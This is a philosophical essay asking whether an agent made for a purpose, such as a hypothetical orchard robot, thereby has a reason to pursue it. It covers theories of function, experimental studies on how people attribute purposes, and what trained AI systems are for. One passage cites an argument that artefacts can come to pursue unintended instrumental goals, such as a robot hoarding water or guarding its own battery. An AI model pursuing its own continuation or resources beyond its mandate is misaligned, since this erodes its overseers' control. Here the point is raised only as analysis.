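# Does Being Made for a Purpose Give an Agent a Reason to Pursue It?

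## The question and the Intended Purpose Thesis

The Intended Purpose Thesis, a claim in moral philosophy, holds that an agent made for a purpose thereby has some reason, perhaps only a weak one, to pursue the purpose its maker intended. If a god made human beings for a particular purpose, the thesis applies to all of us. It also applies to a child whose parents conceived her so that her cells could save a sick brother, and to artificial agents that engineers build to serve, if those agents can act for reasons. Philosophers dispute whether they can.

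Suppose a workshop builds a robot to tend an orchard. The robot can work out what counts for and against an action, and it can act on its conclusion. It has read the workshop's plans and knows what it was built to do. It also knows that the trees would do better with care and that the workshop might switch it off if it refused, but those considerations would apply to anyone in its position, whatever their origin. The robot asks whether having been made to tend the orchard gives it any additional reason to do so.

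### Reasons, motives and duties

The robot is asking for a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of an agent's doing something, whether or not it moves the agent. People also use the word "reason" for a motivating reason, which is what does move someone. *Reasons for Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. But some members of the government may own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and if they are moved by those shares, their motivating reason is different from this normative reason.

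Other reasons merely explain. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the case of missing a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping is a reason why he wasn't there, but he didn't stay away for that reason, as he might have done if he had thought the lecturer dull. He allows that there are plenty of explanatory reasons for what robots do, since a machine's programming and the surroundings that trigger it together account for its behaviour. Citing the workshop's intention would therefore miss the orchard robot's question. The intention explains why a machine with a pruning arm is standing among the apple trees, but it doesn't follow that the intention favours pruning.

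Even if the robot prunes because it thinks "this is what I'm for", that doesn't show that it has a reason to prune. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing and her supposed infidelity motivates it, but nothing justifies it. The robot could likewise be sincerely moved by a consideration that is not a reason to prune.

Jonathan Dancy warns against treating motivating reasons and good reasons as two sorts of thing. He thinks we have one notion of a reason and use it to answer different questions, about what motivates someone to act and about what there is good reason to do. A single fact can answer both, as child obesity does when it justifies the tax and motivates an honest government to pass it. The robot's question is the normative one. A claim that something is a normative reason relates a fact, an agent and a kind of action. Here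 the fact is that the workshop made the robot to tend the orchard, the agent is the robot, and the action is tending the orchard. The workshop no doubt has a reason to want its trees looked after, but the robot may still have no reason to look after them.

Whatever reason the robot has might also be small. You have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, and a reason not to if it will embarrass someone at the table. Each is a pro tanto reason, meaning that it has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. What you have most reason to do depends on how they compare. As *Weighing Explanations* (2015) recounts, John Broome defines pro tanto reasons as the things that count for an act when we explain what someone ought to do by weighing considerations. On this definition, they can favour an act that the person ought not to do. The thesis is about reasons of this sort, so the robot could have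 a reason to tend the orchard and still be right to leave for the hills.

A reason is also weaker than a duty. Suppose you could spend your money on a meal out or on feeding five hungry children. You would enjoy the meal, which is a reason to go, and many people think it is enough to make going permissible. Nobody thinks it obliges you to go, even if the money would otherwise feed only one child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* uses this example to introduce Joshua Gert's distinction between two kinds of weight. A reason's justifying weight is how good it is at making an act permissible. Its requiring weight is how good it is at making a permissible act obligatory. The pleasure of eating out has a fair amount of justifying weight and very little requiring weight.

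On a simpler and quite standard view, every reason has a single weight, and an act is permissible as long as no alternative is supported by weightier reasons. If the robot has a weak reason to tend the orchard and, one slow afternoon, no reason to do anything else, not even to rest, then this view makes idling impermissible. The weak reason becomes a requirement just because it has no competition. Someone who wants the thesis to yield a reason without a duty would do well to adopt Gert's distinction and hold that the reason has justifying weight and little or no requiring weight. The robot could then permissibly keep pruning when it could be doing something somewhat better, without being obliged to prune.

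Sachs (2015) rejects this separation of moral reasons from duties. He defends a model of morality, taken from law, on which moral requirements ground all moral reasons and every moral reason has the same strength. If he is right, the robot has no moral reason to tend the orchard unless morality requires it to, and its design can't give it a weak moral reason. Sachs allows for reasons of other kinds, so a defender of the thesis could reply that the reason from design isn't a moral one, but she would then have to say what kind it is. It doesn't seem to be prudential. The robot has a prudential reason to tend the orchard if the workshop might switch it off for refusing, but that reason comes from the threat, and the robot would have it whatever its makers had built it for.

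### What the robot has to be able to do

A pruning hook also has a purpose, but it has no reason to prune. Joseph Raz, whose work on reasons and norms informs much of this literature, holds that norms apply only to human agents and their actions. *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* points out that, on this view, people may have reasons to do things but objects do not. The paper considers this restriction a shortcoming of Raz's theory because it excludes the norms we apply to artefacts. Taken literally, the restriction excludes the robot as well as the hook. The robot qualifies only if the criterion is the ability to reason rather than being human.

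That ability requires more than clever behaviour. The essay *two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes an agent that fulfils a purpose intelligently from one that acts for reasons. The first responds sensibly to information and cares about the outcome, but it needn't be able to care whether its actions are reasonable, because nature has already made them so. The second is aware of its reasons *as* reasons, and this awareness helps cause its actions. An irrigation system that monitors the soil and opens a valve at the right moment doesn't meet even the first description, though a foraging bee perhaps does. The orchard robot must meet the second to be able to ask its question.

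Lynne Rudder Baker's argument that computers can't act casts doubt on whether anyone could build such a thing. As *Machine Intentions* reconstructs it, an original agent must be able to form intentions, which takes an irreducible first-person perspective, and machines don't have one. The essay makes the fair point that "computers can't act" is a stronger conclusion than "machines are not agents". To reach it, Baker needs the premise that no machine could ever have such a perspective, which is harder to establish than the claim that present technology can't produce one.

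Even if she could establish it, the question about purposes would remain, because a human being whom a god made to keep a garden could ask exactly what the robot asks. The robot is just a convenient example, because we can stipulate what its makers intended and then vary everything else.

### The argument in steps

Here is how someone might answer the robot with a yes. Let P stand for any purpose, such as tending an orchard.

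1. Someone made this agent for P.
2. Any agent that someone makes for P thereby has a pro tanto reason to pursue P.
3. So this agent has a pro tanto reason to pursue P.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its two premises has to accept the conclusion. The first premise is a historical claim, and in the orchard case the plans confirm it. Philosophers have rival theories of what fixes a thing's purpose, which matter when makers disagree or later owners change the use, but everyone in the orchard workshop agreed. The second premise, the Intended Purpose Thesis, is the contentious one, because it moves from a fact about what somebody once intended to a claim about what counts in favour of somebody else's acting.

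The word "thereby" in the second premise means that an agent has a reason to pursue P *because* someone made it for P. A perfect correlation between purposes and reasons wouldn't establish this. Suppose makers were so wise that they only ever made agents for excellent purposes. Every made agent would then have a reason to pursue its purpose, since there is reason to pursue excellent things. Without "thereby", the premise would be true in this case even if being made for a purpose gave no agent a reason to pursue it.

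The conclusion is modest. A critic can't refute the thesis by pointing out that the robot may leave the orchard if it has something better to do, since the conclusion allows for that. Establishing the thesis also wouldn't be enough to show that robots ought to do as their makers intended. A defender would still have to say how much the reason weighs and what other reasons compete with it.

### Versions of the thesis

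The second premise can be read in two very different ways. On the basic version, the workshop's intention is itself the source of the robot's reason. On the derivative version, the intention matters only because of something else, such as the workshop's authority over the robot, the thanks the robot owes it, or the value of looking after an orchard. A derivative reason is a real reason, but it adds no weight beyond that of its source. If the robot should tend the trees because it owes the workshop thanks, weighing both the debt of thanks and the workshop's intention would count the same thing twice.

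People may also disagree about which makers the thesis covers. On the widest version, anyone who makes an agent for a purpose gives it a reason to pursue that purpose. Narrower versions cover only good makers, or only makers with authority over what they make.

A narrow version of this kind is easy to mistake for a derivative one, but a distinction from the literature on weighing reasons helps to separate them. If someone forces you at knifepoint to promise something, many people would say that the promise gives you no reason to keep it. The coercion is a disabler, a fact that stops another fact from being a reason, rather than a reason against keeping the promise, as the cost of a taxi might be. An enabler is a fact that must be true before another fact can be a reason. So one could say that the workshop's intention is itself the robot's reason, and that the workshop's decency merely enables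 it to be one. This is still the basic version, with a condition attached. Someone who thinks the workshop's authority is the *source* of the reason holds the derivative version instead. The two views may have the same implications for every actual robot, but they differ on why the robot should pursue its intended purpose.

One may likewise hold that any purpose gives a reason, or that only worthwhile purposes do. The second option sounds more sensible. But if the trees are dying of thirst, a passer-by with a bucket has some reason to water them, though nobody made the passer-by for that. If the robot has no reason beyond the passer-by's, then its reason comes entirely from the worth of the orchard, and not from its having been made to water the trees. A defender of the basic version who restricts it to worthwhile purposes therefore has to identify a further reason that the robot has and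 the passer-by lacks.

The last choice is whether the reason is a reason to pursue the purpose or, more weakly, only a reason not to thwart it. Suppose the robot can tend the trees, sit in the shade, or cut the trees down. On Chris Tucker's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on weighing, when we compare two options, a reason against one simply is a reason for the other. The stronger version then gives the robot a reason to tend rather than sit, and to tend rather than cut. The weaker version gives it a reason to tend rather than cut and to sit rather than cut, but no reason to tend rather than sit, so a robot that spent its whole existence in the shade would fully respect the weaker reason.

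Four choices with two options each make sixteen versions of the thesis, some much more plausible than others. The boldest is that any maker's intention, whatever the purpose, is enough by itself to give the agent a reason to pursue that purpose. The mildest is that if a good maker has a worthwhile purpose, then something connected with that maker, such as gratitude, gives the agent a reason not to thwart it. An argument for the mild version gives the bold one very little support. For example, showing that the robot shouldn't vandalise the workshop's trees doesn't show that it has any reason to trim them.

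### Four things that usually come with a purpose

In ordinary cases, four other things tend to accompany a maker's intention: a desire that the maker built in, a command, a valuable result, and the agent's own agreement. These, rather than the intention itself, may be why we think the agent has a reason to pursue the maker's purpose. For each of them, there is a version of the orchard case that leaves it out.

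A sensible workshop would build its robot to enjoy looking after trees, so we start with that desire. On a well-known family of views, defended by Bernard Williams and more recently Mark Schroeder, what an agent has reason to do depends on its desires and other motivations. On these views, a robot that loves trees would have a reason to tend them, and it would have the same reason if it had picked up the love from a book. So suppose instead that the workshop builds the robot to tend the orchard but gives it no taste for the work. The robot likes geometry, is indifferent to trees, and would get nothing else it wants by tending them.

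What an agent wants can also differ from what it was made for even when its makers were careful. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), an essay about advanced AI systems, argues that artefacts have no intrinsic principle that limits them to their makers' intended functions. A horse can't become a cow, because its form constrains how it develops. A complex artefact has a weaker unity, which its makers impose from outside. It can fail to do what they intended while still operating just as its actual structure would lead one to expect. It can also come to pursue things nobody specified, as necessary means to the end its makers gave it. An orchard robot, for example, might start hoarding water before a drought or guarding its own battery. If the essay is right, one can't simply infer a robot's intended purpose from what it turns out to want, or what it wants from its makers'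 plans.

Being commanded to do something is also different from being made to do it. A foreman can give orders to a worker he didn't make, and a maker can make an agent without telling it anything. In the second variant, the makers switch the robot on, say nothing to it, and don't expect to give it instructions later. The robot learns what it is for from drawings in a drawer. If its reason to pursue that purpose seems weaker here than in the original case, our judgment about the original case may have been a response to an order. That would raise questions about authority, which apply to employers and governments as much as to makers.

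In the third variant, a blight has killed every tree, so tending them would benefit no plant or person. The workshop nonetheless built the robot to water and prune the dead trees each morning. Somebody in the workshop might be pleased to see this done, which may give the tending a little value, so we can also suppose that nobody there will ever look.

The last factor is consent. If the robot had promised to look after the trees, it would have an ordinary reason to keep its word, regardless of its origin. A robot can't agree to anything before it exists, so any agreement has to be a separate event after its creation. In the fourth variant, nobody asks the robot whether it accepts the job, and it never says that it does. The same is true of a child whose parents conceived her to save her brother, at least while she is small.

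We can also take away all four at once. The robot then doesn't care about trees, has received no orders and has made no promises. Its work would be worth nothing to anyone, but a workshop did intend it to do that work. If this robot has a reason to go round the orchard, some basic version of the thesis is true. If you are confident that it has no reason, that verdict is harder to interpret. Perhaps the intention never was a reason, and any reason the robot had before came from one of the four missing things. Or perhaps the intention is a reason only when some other condition holds, such as the work's having a point, and we have removed that condition. So a negative verdict refutes the boldest version of the thesis but not the versions with conditions attached. Anyone defending those would need a case in which the condition holds and the robot has more reason to do the work than a bystander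 has.

### A duplicate, a poisoner and a dead maker

Three more variants change the maker rather than the things that come with the intention. In the first there is no maker. Lightning strikes a scrapyard and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of the orchard robot. The duplicate has the same abilities, the same liking for trees (if the original has one), and the same orchard in front of it, but nobody intended it to do anything. The first premise of the argument is therefore false of the duplicate, so the argument doesn't show that it has a reason to tend the trees. If you think the two robots nevertheless have exactly the same reasons, that suggests the original's reasons come from something the two share, and so not from its maker's intention.

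The duplicate, however, will seem to remember the workshop and will reasonably believe that somebody built it for the orchard. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable false belief can give someone a normative reason. The standard example, from Williams, is a man who orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, since only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that his reasonable belief gives him a reason. They would disagree about the duplicate in the same way. The simplest way to avoid the issue is to suppose that the duplicate learns about the lightning before it asks its question.

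In the second variant, the maker is malicious and built the robot to poison the orchard. On the widest version of the thesis, the robot has a pro tanto reason to poison the trees, though the harm to the trees and to anyone who eats the fruit presumably outweighs it. On a version that covers only good makers or only worthwhile purposes, the robot has no such reason. Both versions imply that the robot should leave the trees alone, so we can't use this case to decide which is correct. A case in which the harms are equal might help. Suppose the robot can't avoid doing one of two equally harmful things, and its maker intended one of them. If the maker's intention is a reason with even a little weight, the robot should choose the harm its maker intended. A defender of the widest version must either accept this odd advice or explain it away.

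In the third variant, the maker was decent enough but has died, and nobody wants the fruit. Unlike the robot with the blighted trees, this one has a healthy orchard. It could keep the trees flourishing for years, but the apples would fall and rot. The robot no longer has a maker to please, obey or repay. Some people feel that we owe something to the wishes of the dead, as when we carry out a will, and they may feel the same about this case. But most wills concern the dead person's property or people they cared about. Whether the robot resembles an heir, a bequest or neither depends on how making an agent affects the relation between maker and agent.

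## What fixes the purpose of a made thing

The argument's first premise is that someone made this agent for P. That was easy to grant in the orchard case, where everyone in the workshop agreed on the purpose and the plans recorded it. An old flat iron is a harder case. A blacksmith forged it in the 1850s for pressing shirts, and its first owners heated it on the stove. Its current owners have an electric iron and use the old one to hold the kitchen door open. Is it for pressing shirts or for holding doors?

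### Four accounts of function

Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of function, meaning what a thing is for, which sets the standard for whether it works well or is defective. On the most familiar account, the maker's intention determines the function. Timothy Schroeder (2004), in *Functions From Regulation*, gives the example of a stapler. Somebody intended to make objects that would staple paper together, the stapler exists as a result, and the content of that intention gave it its function. If it is full of staples and still doesn't staple, it is defective. On this account, the iron is for pressing shirts, however long people use it to hold a door open.

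The intention account makes it too easy for an object to have a function. If a blacksmith forges a horseshoe to ward off lightning, then on this account warding off lightning is its function, and every such horseshoe is defective. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two philosophers of technology, require more. Their account starts from a use plan, a series of actions, some involving the object, by which a user means to reach a goal. To press a shirt, for example, you heat the iron, test it on a damp cloth and run it over the fabric. On their view, designers devise such plans and pass them on to users, and we can properly say that an object has a function only if we have good grounds for thinking it can do what the plan requires. Nobody has such grounds for the horseshoe. The iron has a function relative to each plan, pressing clothes in the blacksmith's plan and holding the door open in the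 family's.

On a simpler account, a thing's present use is enough to fix its purpose. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper about laws as artefacts, discusses Ehrenberg's distinction between a thing's design function and its use function. Philosophers generally associate the design function with a thing's proper function, the characteristic end that explains why it exists. But the paper points out that even those who equate the two accept that a long-standing use can become the proper function. It concludes that AI-generated text could be law, provided people use it as law. By the same reasoning, the family's iron could by now be a doorstop.

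Other philosophers think a thing's history fixes its purpose. According to the survey *Technological Artifacts in Philosophy*, much of the theory of function began in the philosophy of biology, and philosophers later extended it to artefacts. Ruth Millikan's account is the best known. Suppose some brain activity in ancestral frogs carried information about flies, and this helped those frogs to multiply. On her account, the same activity in a frog today has the function of carrying information about flies, whatever it is doing now. Beth Preston applies a similar idea to artefacts. A tool's proper function is what earlier tools of its kind did that led people to go on making them. Smiths kept making flat irons because flat irons pressed shirts, so the family's iron is for pressing shirts. If a foundry now casts replicas because doorstops sell well, the replicas are for holding doors. An awkward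 result is that a prototype has no proper function yet, however clearly its inventor can say what it is for, because there were no earlier tools of its kind.

Schroeder himself proposes that functions come from regulation. Roughly, a thing has a function if some mechanism detects when it departs from a certain state and corrects it. The thermostat in an electric iron does this for the temperature of the plate. The online essay *Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* makes the related point that when a device keeps track of something in the world, its compensating mechanisms determine what counts as being broken, even if nobody had an explicit intention. The old flat iron has no such mechanism, so on a strict reading it has no function. But the family pushes it back whenever the door drags it aside, and if we count them as part of the mechanism, the iron is for holding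 the door.

The accounts also differ on the robot that lightning produced in the scrapyard. It has no maker and no ancestors, so it has no function on the intention and history accounts. On the regulation account, it has the same function as the original because it has the same self-correcting machinery. On the use account, it has no function until somebody uses it.

The Intended Purpose Thesis depends on the maker's intention, because its premise is that someone *made* the agent for P. Rival accounts of purpose would support different theses, such as that an agent has a reason to do whatever people now use it for. That thesis seems less plausible than the original. If kidnappers force a man to dig a tunnel at gunpoint, the only reason they give him to dig is that he wants to avoid being shot.

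### How people attribute purposes

Psychologists have tested which of these things ordinary judgments respond to. *Purposes in Law and in Life* (De Almeida, Knobe and colleagues 2022) reviews the early studies. In one, an inventor creates a "tog" for catching bugs, but its present owner uses it to collect raindrops. Participants said the tog was for catching bugs. In later studies, a community agreed to stop drinking through some metal tubes and use them only as windchimes, and participants tended to say the tubes were now for making sounds. An established practice, unlike one owner's habit, can apparently change a thing's purpose.

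In *From Artifacts to Human Lives*, Prinzing, Rose and colleagues (2025) asked whether people think about the purpose of a life in the same way. They ran three studies with 3,430 participants. Each participant read four short stories from one of six domains and rated a statement of the form "The purpose of ___ is ___" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Across the studies, the researchers varied what the thing was originally designed for, how it was currently used, how effective it was and whether its use was morally good.

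The first study varied design and practice. Prinzing and Knobe's slides for *From Artifacts to Human Lives* give one of the study's stories in full. A surgeon owns a scalpel whose shape lets it slice the tissue around arteries. Its manufacturer either did or didn't design it for that, and the surgeon has decided to use it either only for that or only for other things. Both factors raised the ratings in every domain. The table gives the estimated effects in points on the seven-point scale.

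| Domain | Original design | Present practice |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 2.48 | 2.33 |
| Social institutions | 2.03 | 3.12 |
| Human lives | 1.87 | 2.42 |
| Sacred objects | 3.20 | 1.02 |
| Animals | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| Body parts | 2.09 | 1.22 |

When people in a story used a sacred object for something its maker hadn't intended, the average rating was near the middle of the scale, although most participants strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. Yet individual participants didn't consistently side with design or with practice. Prinzing and colleagues suggest that each of us may have two concepts of purpose, one for what a thing was originally for and another for what people use it for now. If that's right, "What is the flat iron for?" has two correct answers, and the intention and use accounts may partly answer different questions.

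The second study varied effectiveness and morality. A company's sweets contained either a nutritious substance or an addictive one with cocaine-like effects, and a rebel fought for either justice or tyranny. Effectiveness raised the ratings by about a point on average. Morality made very little difference, and a planned test found no sign that it mattered more for human lives than for anything else.

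The third study swapped makers and users. In the usual version of the sweet-company story, the siblings who own the company founded it and an outside firm now manages it. In this version, original design raised the ratings by 2.99 points and present practice by 1.34. When the firm had founded the company for the siblings and they now ran it, the figures were 0.93 and 3.52. So the owners' aims counted for more, whether the owners were makers or users. The researchers think people treat owners as authorities over the purposes of institutions, and gods as authorities over the purposes of sacred objects. The evidence about gods is less clear, because design and practice had almost equal effects (1.84 and 1.87) when humans made the sacred object and a god later used it.

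Human lives showed no such pattern. When a god had created the person, design raised the ratings by 1.73 points and practice by 2.46. The figures barely changed in the reversed story, in which people existed before their own birth and created their own lives, and a god later used them. The participants evidently thought a god's plan matters somewhat to what a life is for, but gave it no special authority.

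De Almeida and colleagues had earlier compared rules with physical objects in four studies. In one story, an aristocrat discovers old landmines on his estate and builds a wall to protect the poor families who walk across the land. Over the years he becomes prejudiced against them, until he cares only that the wall keeps out everyone but nobles. Other participants read the same story with a rule against trespassing instead of a wall, and in some stories the aim changed from bad to good. The 145 American participants tended to choose the current aim as the purpose of both walls and rules, and they were no more likely to attribute a good purpose than a bad one. A second study, with 150 Brazilian lawyers and law students, found the same for rules.

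The other two studies removed the conflict between past and present. In their scenario, a city council votes unanimously to ban houses on its hillsides, 30 councillors because they want to raise land values and 20 because they want to protect the people living there from landslides. A new group of 145 Americans gave more support to whichever aim the majority had, but on average they agreed that the minority's aim was also a purpose of the law. The answers of 101 Brazilian lawyers also depended on morality. They tended to accept a minority's aim as a purpose of the law if it was good and to reject it if it was bad. The two groups differed in nationality as well as training, so we can't be sure that legal training explains the difference.

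Experiments like these are good evidence about the concept of purpose. They show, for instance, that most people don't think a thing's purpose is fixed forever when someone makes it. But the participants only rated statements about what things are for, not whether anyone had a reason to do anything. You can agree that a company's purpose is to sell addictive sweets without thinking that its staff have any reason to sell them. Even if the researchers had asked about reasons, they would have learned only what people believe about them, and those beliefs can be wrong. De Almeida and colleagues do conclude that judges have a pro tanto reason to interpret a law's purpose as ordinary people would, because people need to be able to understand the laws that bind them. But that reason comes from fairness to the public, not from the purpose itself.

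### Makers who disagree, change their minds or keep quiet

Suppose two partners built the orchard robot, one to grow apples for sale and the other to have shady trees for picnics. Both aims require living trees, so we can fairly say that together they made it to keep the trees alive. If one partner had wanted the trees to flourish and the other wanted them to wither, they would have had no common purpose, and we could say only that each made it for something different.

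*Doing Things with Things*, a work on the design and use of everyday objects, observes that designing is thoroughly social: designers consult users, and users make demands. An intention account therefore needs a theory of what it is for a group to intend something. Going by the majority makes sense for a council, which has a procedure that lets a majority act for the whole, but two partners who disagree have no majority, and most workshops never vote. A defender of the basic version could say instead that each partner's intention gives the robot a separate reason. This is coherent, since reasons often conflict, but it has the strange result that a robot designed by a committee whose members disagree has more reasons than one designed by a single person.

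When makers change their minds, the timing matters. If the workshop switches from apples to vines before finishing the robot, the robot is for tending vines. If it switches a year after the robot started work, the intended purpose is still tending apple trees, because that is what the makers intended when they made it. Their new wish might matter as a request or an order, but it can't change that earlier intention. Participants favoured Lord Bacon's later aim, but he changed both what he wanted from the wall and how he used it, so we can't tell which change influenced their answers. It is also harder to separate intentions held during making from later ones when making takes a long time. Parents who conceive a child to save her brother may have different hopes for her by the time she is born, and they go on shaping her for years.

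A purpose that nobody tells the agent about is less of a problem for the first premise. If the workshop built the robot for the orchard, that was true before the robot found the drawings, and would have been true even if they had burned. The robot's ignorance affects whether it can act on the purpose. A perspectivist will add that the purpose gives the robot no reason until it finds out, though an objectivist needn't agree.

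One purpose can also serve another. The workshop made the robot to prune the trees, so that they would produce better apples and earn the workshop more money. Suppose the land would earn more as a car park. The robot's purpose favours felling the trees if it was simply made to make money, but favours continuing to prune if it was made to prune. Neither description is quite right, because the makers planned to make money by pruning. Felling the trees would make money in a way they hadn't planned, while pruning a doomed orchard would follow their method after it had stopped serving its purpose. A defender has to say which part of the plan gives the robot its reason. Perhaps the most natural answer is that the robot has a reason to carry out the plan while it still makes sense, and that the plan doesn't cover turning the land into a car park.

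### Evolution as a supposed designer

Evolution did not design humans to reproduce, though people sometimes say it did. Natural selection happens when creatures differ in ways they can inherit, and some of those differences lead to more offspring than others. Nobody has a goal in mind, compares ways of reaching it and picks one. A breeder who mates her best herding dogs does all three, so we can truly say that she bred their puppies to herd sheep. Nobody bred wild wolves to hunt, however well they do it. So the Intended Purpose Thesis does not imply that every human being has some reason to have children, as it would if evolution had designed us to reproduce.

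On a history account, evolved things still have functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and breed. This explains why hearts exist without mentioning anyone's intention. But the heart is only a part of an animal. Reproduction passes on the parts that work well, and it would take a further argument to show that a whole human being is for reproducing.

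Natural selection has no intentions, but it is easy to see why people talk of design in evolution. In the third study by Prinzing and colleagues, what a body part had evolved to do raised ratings of its purpose by about two points, much as a manufacturer's design did for a tool. This is evidence of how people use the word "purpose", which has no bearing on whether natural selection has intentions.

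A religious believer might reply that a god used evolution to make us. Our purpose would then be whatever the god intended, which needn't be reproduction. We couldn't infer that purpose from the god's use of evolution, any more than we could infer what a sculptor meant by a statue from her use of a chisel.

### What a trained AI system is for

Trained AI systems fall somewhere between a tool and an evolved creature. Developers choose some data and an objective, which is a quantity that training adjusts the system to raise or lower, but they don't write out the behaviour that emerges. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, mentions a well-known algorithm for allocating extra medical care. It was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs, but its designers had it optimise for past healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. The result was a systematic bias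 in access to care, with Black patients sicker than White ones.

The algorithm malfunctioned if we judge it by the aim of finding the neediest patients. On a history account, though, it may have worked perfectly, because training kept whatever helped it to predict costs. An insurer that used it only to forecast its budget would have had no reason to call it faulty.

Hilbert thinks human intentions shape such systems at every stage. Someone chooses the objective, someone selects the data, a company (often a different one) decides where to deploy the system and with what instructions, a user types a request, and somebody is responsible for watching what happens afterwards. Hilbert wants to apportion legal liability among these people, and a court needs a list of their contributions to do that. The list is less useful for establishing the first premise. As Hilbert says, hardly anyone intends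 the harmful outputs, so people can be responsible for a result that was no part of the system's purpose. Nor do various intentions at different stages combine into a single purpose that the system was made for.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, holds that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word of a text. Engineers don't know what most of the parts inside such a system do, and Hurshman (2024) argued that these parts therefore can't get functions from the engineers' intentions. The abstract replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures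 that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of those structures, but they wanted the concrete to withstand the sea. Since the minerals contribute to that by forming the structures, the abstract concludes that forming them is the minerals' function. The parts of a neural network can likewise get functions from what people want the whole system to do.

This is a good answer to Hurshman, and it also helps with the orchard robot, whose makers might not have known how half of its circuits helped it prune. But the argument for preferring deployment functions to training functions is that researchers who study the insides of AI systems mostly want to know how well those systems do what we now use them for. That gives researchers a reason to care about present use, but it doesn't show that present use settles what anyone made the system for. The "or" in the definition also lets a system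 have different functions from its designer, deployer and user at the same time. The Pioneer Centre for AI's Danish research programme, *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, still lists as an open question how training objectives, the tasks of the whole system and the intentions of designers and users are related.

With general-purpose systems, it is harder to say when the making ends. Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss SmartCredit, a system for judging credit risk that began as a general network. With different training data, the same program could have ended up doing a different job. Whoever wrote the program didn't make it for credit scoring, so if anyone did, it was the people who trained it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes Carrara and Vermaas's view that an artefact's identity depends on both what people designed it to do and the social setting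 in which they deploy it. If that's right, making might continue after training. A bank that sets a general assistant to chase debts might have created a new artefact, and the bank would be one of its makers.

The developer could object that it made the assistant to do whatever customers reasonably ask, which includes chasing debts, just as picking plums would be one task for a robot built to do odd jobs around a farm. On this view, the general purpose belongs to the developer and the bank is only a user. Whether that is correct depends on how much the bank changed the assistant. The bank looks like a user if it wrote a page of instructions, but like a maker if it retrained the assistant for months until little of the old behaviour was left. In the many cases in between, it may be indeterminate whether anyone made the assistant to chase debts.

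## Can a maker's intention alone create a reason?

On the basic version of the Intended Purpose Thesis, the workshop's intention is itself a reason for the orchard robot to tend the trees. This reason does not depend on the workshop's authority, the robot's gratitude or the value of the apples. There is a fair amount to say for this view, though critics find it mysterious.

We already let makers set standards for artefacts. A corkscrew ought to pull corks, and the natural explanation is that somebody made it for that. It takes further argument to show that an agent has reason to do what it was made to do. Still, it would be a little surprising if a maker's intention lost all relevance once the artefact could understand it.

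People also care about where they came from. A girl who learns at fifteen that her parents conceived her to save her brother may be touched or furious, but she'll probably think the news has some bearing on how she should live.

Acts of will often create reasons. If you promise to feed your neighbour's cat, you have a reason to feed it that you didn't have yesterday, even though the cat's needs haven't changed. If your neighbour asks you to take in a parcel, the request gives you a reason to do it. So a critic can't dismiss the thesis by claiming that nobody can create a reason just by willing something. Whether making an agent for a purpose is enough like promising or asking to create a reason depends on how those acts work.

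### Three ways to give someone a reason

The philosopher David Enoch opens *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) with an example of one person giving another a reason. He is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't much interest you, so you have no reason to read it. Then he asks you to look at the draft, and now you do have a reason. In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch distinguishes this from two less puzzling cases.

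One way to give someone a reason is to point it out. Suppose someone is about to tell a colleague how little he thinks of him, and you mention the harm a scene would do to the department. You have given him a reason to keep quiet only in the sense that you drew his attention to one he already had.

Someone can also give you a reason by triggering it. When a grocer raises the price of milk, she gives you a reason to buy less. You already had a reason to save money, and hence to buy less milk if the price went up, and the grocer met that condition. She needn't have meant to give you a reason, or even have known that you exist.

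Enoch calls what happens with the draft *robust* reason-giving and analyses it through the asker's intentions. The asker intends to give you a reason and communicates this intention. He intends you to recognise it, and the reason to depend on your recognising it. Suppose you don't care about Enoch's requests, but you read his draft because the head of department overheard him and you want to keep her happy. You have read the draft, but his request hasn't worked as a request. Threats are different, since a mugger doesn't mind whether you hand over your wallet out of respect for his intentions or to stay alive.

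Having the right intentions isn't enough for robust reason-giving. In an example Enoch takes from David Estlund, the small son of a brutal dictator "orders" you to do something. If you refuse, his father will punish innocent people, so you have an excellent reason to obey. You have that reason because you should prevent the brutality, and the boy has merely triggered it. His order fails as an order because you have no standing reason to do what he tells you. Enoch concludes that robust reason-giving is itself a special kind of triggering. A request succeeds only if the person asked already has a reason, within limits, to do what the requester asks.

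In this scheme, the workshop's intention could be evidence of reasons. If careful people designed a robot to water these trees daily, that's evidence that the trees need daily watering. But a passer-by who found the drawings would learn the same thing. The intention could also trigger reasons the robot already has, such as a reason not to disappoint people. A defender of the basic version can't use that, because the robot's reason would then come from the disappointment, not from the intention itself.

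Robust reason-giving fits worse, though it looks more promising. The workshop intended the robot to tend the trees, but it needn't have intended the robot to have a *reason* to tend them, and engineers who think of their product as a machine probably never considered the matter. In the variant where the robot learns its purpose from drawings in a drawer, they also never told it anything. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, which adapts Enoch's theory, defines a request as an attempt to create *and communicate* a reason that falls short of an obligation, so an intention the workshop never tried to communicate doesn't count as a request.

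The makers could fix this by leaving the robot a letter, as a god could by revelation. But then the robot would get its reason from the letter, when it read it, and someone who had no part in building the robot could also have written one. Perhaps a maker's letter would carry more weight than a stranger's, but that would be because makers have some special standing, which the basic version is supposed to do without.

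### Does a standing reason lie behind the thesis?

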